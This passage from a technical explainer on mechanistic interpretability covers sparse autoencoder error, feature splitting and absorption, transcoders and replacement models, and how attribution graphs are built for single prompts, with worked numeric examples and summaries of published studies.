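Keeping the error e = x − x̂ as an extra node restores exactness, but e has no interpretation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds this node for Gemma 2 2B, holding e fixed at its value on the original input, and the model's outputs stay the same.

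Features also take more work to obtain than neurons, because someone has to train the SAEs. Trained SAEs are already available for some models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, Google's free collection for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing an activation as SAEs do. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), researchers prefer learned features largely because these features score higher than neurons in automated tests of interpretability, yet many transcoder features track a single neuron.

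### How much an SAE misses

The size of the error depends heavily on the measure. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of one layer of GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in their place. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale, where 0% means GPT-4 predicts text as badly as it does with the activations set to zero and 100% means it predicts as well as it does with the real ones. But with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

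Both figures describe the same SAE. Setting the activation to zero ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If, for illustration, the model's normal prediction loss is 2 and setting the activation to zero raises it to 12, a score of 98.2% corresponds to a loss of 2.18. Loss falls slowly with more training, so a rise of 0.18 can cancel the improvement from a large part of the training.

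Another common measure, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains, can mislead in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduce almost exactly, but they leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models in the study, the standard SAEs miss between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance. The error also varies between layers of the same model. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the Gemma 2 2B SAEs leave 6% of the total variance unexplained in the first layer and 53% in a late one.

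Better SAEs may not remove all of this error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied e in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting the best linear map from x to e. The map predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The predicted part probably contains features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrank as the dictionaries grew. With the number of active features held fixed, the unpredicted part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, and fell somewhat in other layers.

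Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part separately. These left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part, modestly more than the 54% in the predictable part. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise. Gao and colleagues had already found that their error curves fit better with a constant term, which doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. Both results extrapolate from dictionaries of limited size, but they suggest that some of what a network represents is not a sparse sum of directions.

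### Features that are too narrow

Even the part that an SAE reconstructs well may come in inconvenient pieces. In feature splitting, several narrow features take the place of one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. (These features came from a type of transcoder, but SAE features split in the same way.)

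Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues mention features that amount to "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Suppose that the activation for New York is u + n, where u is the direction for U.S. cities, n is a perpendicular direction for New York, and both have length 1. An SAE with separate entries for u and n needs two active features of strength 1, so the entries of z add up to 2. An entry along the diagonal between u and n gives the same reconstruction with a single feature of strength √2 (about 1.41). Training favours the single feature because its loss is lower, and the U.S. city feature then stays inactive on New York. A circuit for a prompt about New York would have no node for "U.S. city", even if the network uses that information.

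Measures of prediction quality can barely change even when absorption gets worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.5% of the prediction loss with the smallest training budget and 99.7% with a budget 100 times larger, while the absorption score worsened from about 0.10 to 0.21.

Smaller dictionaries have more general features but capture less of the network's computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead group related features by hand into "supernodes". This is laborious and probably loses information, and different members of a group can be active on different prompts. They expect a lasting solution to need features at several levels of generality, and designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) now learn such a hierarchy. Barez and colleagues still list splitting and absorption among the failures of SAEs, along with duplicate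 features and features that change with the random seed used in training.

### Signs of a wrong choice

With attention heads, problems tend to appear when researchers remove several at once. The worst sets of heads that Wang and colleagues found in their stricter test usually mixed several classes and had no evident meaning. This suggests the network's steps don't follow the boundaries between heads.

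Circuits made of neurons often include a node that has a strong effect but an odd description. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un". It might have a second role that matters here, or the description might be wrong, and we can't tell which from the circuit alone.

With learned features, the clearest sign of a poor approximation is a large error node. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Feature splitting is easier to miss because a graph for one prompt can look clear. It becomes visible when the prompt is reworded and different features appear, although the model gives the same answer.

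Researchers can also mislabel a sound feature. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, based on the text that followed it. The feature actually responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. They were able to correct the label because they could test every addition problem in the range they were studying, which is impossible for most behaviours in ordinary language.

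Tracing the same behaviour with a different kind of node is a useful check. The six groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit match the groups of learned features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The match is encouraging because both the model and the kind of node were different. But Arora and colleagues knew the earlier result when they chose 23 of their 257 neurons by hand, so the match is stronger evidence for the broad sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin than for any particular node.

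## Fit a sparse substitute for the layers that will not split

A circuit needs connections as well as nodes, and MLP layers make the connections between SAE features hard to measure. If one SAE describes the residual stream just before an MLP layer and another describes the layer's output, the neurons between them act on the sum of all the features present, so the effect of one feature on another varies with the input. A researcher can estimate the effect for one input, by taking gradients or by deleting the feature and running the model again, but can't read it from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues consider SAEs a poor basis for circuits because they decompose representations rather than computations.

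A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer with a wide, sparse network that predicts the layer's output from its input. For example, the neuron from earlier computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to detect when two features are both present. With an SAE on each side of the layer, the effect of x₁ on a "both" feature is 1 when x₂ is present and 0 when it is absent. In a transcoder, "both" is a unit with its own incoming weights. Its weighted sum, x₁ + x₂ − 1, splits exactly between the inputs, and the only nonlinear step is the unit's threshold.

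The transcoder doesn't help in this small example, because its unit copies a neuron that already had one clear meaning. It should help when a layer spreads a computation over many polysemantic neurons, but how often real transcoders help in this way is less clear than researchers first assumed.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The simpler design has one transcoder for each MLP layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, which describes an open-source training library, write it as

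z = JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the input to the MLP layer, z holds the feature activations, and m̂ is the prediction of the layer's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for each feature, and otherwise outputs zero. The equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but training compares m̂ with the MLP layer's output instead of with h.

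The transcoder has the same form as a basic MLP layer, but with many more units and far fewer of them active. An MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, while one of Google's transcoders for it has about 262,000 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. Ignoring attention and normalisation, the direct connection from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's column of W_dec and the later feature's row of W_enc. This is a virtual weight like those between MLP layers, and it is the same on every input.

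Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, the prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k.

A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 decoder matrices for this instead of 17.

The extra matrices make the resulting graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by its size, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. A per-layer transcoder then has a similar feature at each of those layers. Ameisen and colleagues use an analogy prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen. The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into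 features at the first layer.

The merged cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but its steps may no longer match the model's. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism, no matter how well the transcoder predicts each layer's output.

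### What training rewards

Ameisen and colleagues train the whole cross-layer transcoder at once by minimising

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i).

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. Here y_ℓ is the true output of layer ℓ, a_i is the activation of feature i, and w_i is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The researcher chooses the constants λ and c.

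As in an SAE, a larger λ makes the substitute sparser but less accurate, so researchers choose to accept part of the error to get a smaller graph.

The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1: tanh(0.1) is about 0.1, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is 0.99999. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. It pushes weak activations toward zero but barely affects strong ones, so it causes less of the shrinkage we saw in SAEs that penalize a plain sum of activations. Without the factor ‖w_i‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the predictions by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

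Because the penalty levels off, a strongly active feature that writes to ten layers adds about as much to the loss as one that writes to a single layer, whereas ten separate features would add ten times as much. Training therefore favours merging similar features across layers, even if the model computes them separately. Neither term measures how the prediction changes when the input changes, so a transcoder can score well on both and still respond to an intervention quite differently from the layer it replaces.

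### How large the error is

Suppose an MLP layer's true output is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2, and the squared length of the true output is 3² + 1² = 10, so the normalised error is 0.2 / 10 = 2%.

Squaring makes errors look small. In this example, the error vector is about 0.45 long and the output about 3.16, so the error is 14% of the output's length but only 2% when both are squared. The percentage also depends on the denominator. Many papers divide the squared error by the variance of the outputs, which ignores whatever part of the output is the same on every input. If the variance were 1, the same squared error would count as 20%.

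The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features. Its normalised error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5% with 88 features active per token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and its error was 21.7% with 235 active. If we take square roots as before, the typical error is about a third of the size of the output in the 18-layer model and nearly half in Haiku.

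In both models the error fell as the dictionary grew, but larger dictionaries take more computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take more than 3,800 hours.

### Running all the substitutes together

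Substitutes that each have a low error may still perform poorly together. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, the original network with every MLP layer's output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. Attention and normalisation run as usual. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

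That figure depends on how they chose the prompts. They sampled short pieces of text at random and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with confidence below 80%. The cutoff excludes easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, where almost any substitute would agree with it, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

Errors build up in the replacement model because each substitute receives the output of earlier ones. Let f be an MLP layer, g its substitute, h the correct input, and e the error that earlier substitutes have left in that input. The error in the substitute's output is then

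g(h + e) − f(h) = [g(h + e) − f(h + e)] + [f(h + e) − f(h)].

The first bracket is the substitute's error on the damaged input, which is unlike its training data because that data came from the original model. The second is the change that the damaged input would cause in the original layer, so even a perfect substitute would not remove it. The residual stream also carries e to every later layer, where it can alter the attention weights.

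How fast the total error grows depends on how the individual errors combine. Suppose each of 17 substitutes adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and nothing amplifies them, their sum has a length of about √17, or 4.1. If they all point the same way and each layer enlarges the incoming error by 10%, the total is about 40. Researchers who study a single prompt can avoid this accumulation by adding back what each substitute misses, as the error node does for an SAE.

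### Open reproductions and an image model

Anthropic has not released its transcoders or training code, so open reproductions are a useful check. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, leaving 20% to 30% unexplained. The Llama transcoder has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers and took 17 hours to train on eight H100s.

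Draye and colleagues also had to compress the training data. The Llama model's activations on 300 million tokens would fill about 20 terabytes, and compression reduced this to about 4. But storing each number in 8 bits introduces an error of 12.5%, so the transcoder learns from data that are already approximate. They also tried to train directly for the replacement score, which measures how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The results were noisy and unstable, so they went back to minimising the reconstruction error.

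Transcoders have also worked on an image generator. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) fitted them to FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. In the layers they studied, the model keeps separate residual streams for the prompt and the picture. It applies the same MLP layers at every step, but the inputs to those layers change considerably between steps, so Mazur and colleagues gave each transcoder the current step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

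They also tested whether predicting a layer's output is harder than reconstructing it. At three layers in each stream, they trained SAEs and transcoders of the same design. The SAE received the MLP layer's output, the same vector it had to produce, while the transcoder received only the layer's input. At the same number of active features, the transcoders' errors were similar or slightly lower, so having to model the nonlinearity did not reduce accuracy in this model.

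The transcoders covered the two streams unequally. In pruned graphs that explain a feature in the text stream, transcoder features supplied 84% of that feature's input. For features in the image stream they supplied only 46%, and error nodes supplied another 30%. (These error nodes also include contributions that the search for the graph did not follow up.)

### Features that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski examined what transcoders add to the neurons that they replace. Their models all have gated MLP layers, whose neurons multiply one weighted sum, u, by a nonlinear function of another, g. When g is large and positive, the function returns roughly g itself, so the neuron's activation is about

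gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)².

The activation is strongly positive when u + g is large and strongly negative when u − g is far from zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, a positive one whose input direction is the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors and a negative one whose input direction is their difference.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and use a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match can't be a coincidence, because two random directions in a stream with 2,560 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

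Neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers across 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, according to the paper's summary. The share depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, it ranged from 38% to 83% two thirds of the way through each model. With a cut-off of 0.7, the average over the second half of the layers ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half in only seven of the 13. Early layers usually have fewer neuron features.

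These features make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of its activations, because each is active more than ten times as often as an average feature of the other kind. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are 9% of the dictionary but produce 64% of the activations. They aren't perfect copies of their neurons. At one layer of that model, a typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron is among the 32 strongest.

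### Pruned neurons as a substitute

If so many features copy neurons, a researcher might skip the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this by keeping a fixed number of neurons, between 32 and 128, on each token and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the squared error was at first larger than if they had always predicted the layer's average output.

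They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output. They measured how far each substitute moved the model's output probabilities from the original's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The corrected neurons gave a lower divergence than the transcoders but a higher reconstruction error. Adding more trained terms reduced the reconstruction error but did not lower the divergence.

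This combination is possible because later layers don't use every part of an MLP layer's output equally. In the earlier example, the true output was (3, 1), and the transcoder's prediction of (2.8, 0.6) had a squared error of 0.2. A prediction of (2, 1) has a squared error of 1. But if later layers use only the second number, the error in (2, 1) doesn't affect them, while the error in the transcoder's prediction does. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure that transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

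But the comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence and did not tune the transcoders this way. The correction also changes what each neuron writes to the residual stream, so the corrected neurons are themselves a post-hoc approximation, though a much simpler one.

### The features that do not copy neurons

A substitute can produce the right output and still respond wrongly when its input changes. At x = 1, for example, x² and x both equal 1, but their slopes are 2 and 1. A layer with many inputs and outputs has a slope for each input-output pair, and the matrix of these slopes is called the Jacobian. The slopes matter for circuits because an edge in a circuit is a claim about how one part responds to another.

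Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP layer, again by cosine similarity. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The features that copy a neuron reached the same value alone, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, an MLP pruned to an equal number of neurons, without any correction, did as well as the full transcoder or better. An edge through a feature that doesn't copy a neuron may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model. However, the test covers only very small changes to the input, and interventions on circuits usually make large ones.

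They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. The table gives their results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Top-k transcoders keep a fixed number of features active on each token, here 64.

| Type of transcoder | Features in total | Found in both runs | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
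| Top-k | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| Top-k | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

Most recurring features in the top-k transcoders are neuron features, except at the largest size, where just under half are. The number of recurring features levels off near 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer. Many of the remaining features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which helps explain why they differ between runs.

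The JumpReLU transcoder doesn't fit this account. At least 54,000 of its features recurred without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave them unexplained. Since Anthropic's transcoders and most of the 13 open ones use JumpReLU, it is too early to dismiss every feature that doesn't copy a neuron as an accident of training.

Their results on addition in Llama 3.1 8B are also ambiguous. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the stream. Of these, 63 closely match neurons. Removing the 63 reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, which suggests that the 24 can matter once the others are gone.

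Transcoders do have features for some specific concepts that neurons lack. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked out the feature and the neuron that best detected each pair in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. Weak activations were also easier to interpret in transcoder features than in neurons, although the strongest activations were about equally clear in both.

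### Why neurons did worse in Anthropic's tests

Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders of both kinds clearly beat neurons on every measure they used. The two studies pruned neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues set every activation below a single threshold to zero, with no trained correction. A single threshold suits some layers badly. In Qwen 3 4B, for example, the cutoff for a layer's strongest activations grows about tenfold from early to late layers. The threshold also removes strongly negative activations, which carry information in a gated layer.

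The results don't contradict each other, because Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that pruned neurons did worse than transcoders until they added the correction. But the studies compared the neurons with different kinds of transcoders. Anthropic's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model is cross-layer and has 10 million features, while nearly all the transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski tested are smaller and cover one layer each. Nobody has yet compared corrected neurons with a large cross-layer transcoder on the same model.

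Many researchers may choose between these methods based on the computing resources they require. The correction for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights, while a transcoder with 262,000 features for the same layer has about 1.3 billion. For a circuit that runs mainly through late layers, it makes sense to try the neurons first.

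## Build the graph for one prompt

The weights between a transcoder's features, called virtual weights, are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read a single circuit from them that covers all prompts, but found most of the connections hard to understand. In their 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear link to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on what the model does with ordinary text.

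Tracing a single prompt removes most of this interference, because only about a hundred features are active at each token and the rest contribute nothing. Circuit tracing therefore usually produces an attribution graph, which covers one prompt and one output.

### From the replacement model to a local one

The replacement model often predicts a different next token from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for the chosen prompt:

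1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. They put the transcoders in place of the MLP layers and freeze the attention weights and divisors at the recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the recorded MLP output and add the difference back as a constant.

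They call the result a local replacement model. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes affect later nodes, but nothing in the graph affects them, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The match is guaranteed because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Even a useless transcoder would give an exact match. Suppose a layer computes x² and x is 3 on our prompt. The table compares two substitutes for the layer, each with its error at x = 3 added back as a constant.

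| Transcoder | Prediction at x = 3 | Error added back | Corrected output at x = 3 | Corrected output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both substitutes return the right answer, 9, at x = 3. At x = 4, both fail to return the layer's output of 16. So an exact match on the prompt is no evidence that the transcoder and the model share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

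*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a researcher can avoid error nodes by using every MLP neuron as a node, but this makes the graph much larger. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or about 348,000 neurons per token, while transcoders with 50 active features per layer would give 1,700 nodes per token. The researcher must also replace the neurons' nonlinear functions with linear ones before computing edges between them.

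### Edge weights

After the freezing, the only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' own thresholds. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is therefore a simple product:

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t), where w(s → t) = enc_t · (J dec_s).

Here a_s is the activation of the source, dec_s is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and enc_t is the vector the target uses to read it. The matrix J carries a vector from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. If both features are at the same token position, one route is the residual stream, which passes the vector on unchanged. Other routes go through attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector by W_O W_V and by its frozen attention weight. Normalisation divides by the recorded divisors. With a cross-layer transcoder, we sum this product over all the layers that s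 writes to before t reads.

Everything in J is constant for the prompt. The stream that t reads is a sum of vectors that earlier nodes wrote, each multiplied by a constant matrix, and the encoder multiplies this sum by another fixed vector. Multiplication acts on each term separately, so the incoming edges add up exactly to the target's pre-activation, the number it compares with its threshold. (Any biases add a constant.)

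Here is an invented example for a feature with a threshold of 1. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation of their own, so we assign them a value of 1.

| Source | Activation | Weight to the target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at an earlier token | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature at the same token | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Token embedding | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error node | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

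The total is above the threshold, so the target is active with a strength of 2.5. The first feature matters most, but 0.8 of the total comes from an error node and has no explanation.

Because pre-activations are sums, some computations need an intermediate step. Suppose a feature reads two numbers directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pre-activations for these two problems have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since each pair of problems uses the same four numbers in the same places. So the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which means it can't respond only to sums equal to 5. When Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features that perform the intermediate step. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it feeds features for sums ending in 5.

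*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes an efficient way to compute the edges. A single backward pass from a target, with gradients blocked at the frozen parts and at the MLP outputs, gives the exact effect of every earlier node on that target. The software starts from the most likely next tokens, at most ten, and then repeats the pass for the features. The number of active features grows with prompt length, so users can cap how many they trace.

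### The "DAG" example

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the name of a made-up organisation. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". They then traced the graph back from the logit for "DAG".

Three paths lead to the "DAG" logit, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three separate features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the D at the start of the word matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one group. Each word's group has edges to features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These connect to a "say DAG" feature and to the logit. The edges from the words run through attention heads, which copy information to the final position, where the MLP layers amplify it. Each word's group also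 has a direct edge to the logit that passes through no further MLP layer. Two other groups, "in an acronym" and "in an N at the start of an acronym", also raise the logit.

The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, even though the prompt already includes its initial, N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, and the graph leaves out such effects.

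### What frozen attention hides

Suppose an attention head can attend to two positions, with scores of 2 and 0, and the score of 2 depends entirely on one feature. Softmax gives the positions weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Removing the feature makes both scores 0 and both weights 0.5. If the head copies a signal of strength 10 from the first position and nothing from the second, its real output falls from 8.8 to 5. The frozen graph keeps the original weights and has no edge for this effect, so it predicts no change.

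This omission is minor for some prompts. Hanna and colleagues note that the edges are exact if we take the attention weights as given, and those weights may not be the interesting part of the computation. But Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which the omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

One example is the "Aunt Sally" text, which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Its graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the logit for "Sally". In effect, the graph explains that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why the attention heads attended to that word instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this may be a step backwards, since researchers had already explained the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models.

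In the second failure, the missing step is harder to guess. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", from the token "B" itself and from features that promote "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. With further work by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to respond to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and they confirmed through interventions that these features play a crucial role.

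The error nodes would not reveal this problem, because they contain only what the transcoders missed in the MLP outputs. A graph with perfect transcoders and no error would still omit the choice of 1945. The usual interventions can also fail to reveal it, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in those experiments too.

### Inactive features

Attribution graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, although a feature's inactivity can determine the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to known and unknown names. Features for known names suppress the model's "can't answer" features.

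Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the rest of the prompt and −5 from features for a famous name. Its pre-activation is −2, so its activation is 0 and it doesn't appear in the graph. The −5 edge doesn't appear either, because edges lead only to nodes in the graph. With an unknown name, the −5 is absent and the feature's activation is 3. To explain why the model invented an answer about an unknown person, a researcher needs to find out what kept this feature inactive.

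A researcher who already suspects that a particular feature matters can add it to the graph. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues had some idea of what they were looking for, so they could narrow the search by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one of the two. They also suggest looking for features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

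Statistics from large amounts of text don't solve the problem of interference in the virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter it out by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are seldom active together, so the filter tends to remove the connection between them even though it matters.

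### Attribute the attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of the missing attention step. They use the fact that a score splits exactly over pairs of sources. If SAEs break the stream at each position into features, then (normalisation aside)

score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (W_Q v_f) · (W_K v_g) + terms with biases and errors.

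Here f runs over the features at the query's position and g over those at the key's position. Their activations are a_f and a_g, and their directions are v_f and v_g. A researcher can sort the terms by size and read the largest pairs. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 pairs, and every head has a score for every pair of positions.

This is only useful if we know which heads to look at. Ordinary transcoder graphs make that hard to work out, because an edge between features many layers apart can combine a huge number of paths through the heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connect only features in adjacent layers. Each edge can then pass through at most one head in a row. The contribution of one head to the edge from s to t is

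a_s a_t × (attention weight) × v_t · (W_O W_V v_s).

They call this the head loading.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the scores show two steps. Heads at the first "Sally" match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the previous token, and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to compute scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names for an aunt. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

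The important heads for the multiple-choice question generally attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. The model's answer changed when Kamath and colleagues injected these features into a wrong option and suppressed them at option B. They then tried to trace how the features at "1945" arise. They found features for the end of World War II, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the graph still doesn't show how the model recognises the right year.

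The method also found a mechanism that ordinary edges would not show. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, generic features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer. The main difference is which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' scores, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. There was no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

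### What the repair costs

Pairs of features explain a score, but the head's output depends on the attention weight. In the softmax example, the pairs explain the score of 2 but not the weight of 0.88, which also depends on the other position's score of 0. If that score were also 2, both weights would be 0.5. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determine how attention is divided between positions.

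A few labelled pairs can also make a head look simpler than it is. After a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the query's position interacts with a feature for the token after "Mary". Features for aunts' and uncles' names at the two positions also interact. Several other pairs contribute, and Kamath and colleagues call their own picture of this case a dramatic oversimplification.

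With SAEs, unlike with transcoders, edges through the MLP layers are not linear. They are therefore computed from gradients and may be accurate only for activations very close to the prompt's own. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried did worse. When they used SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers, or substitutes for the attention layers themselves, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

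### Replace the attention layers

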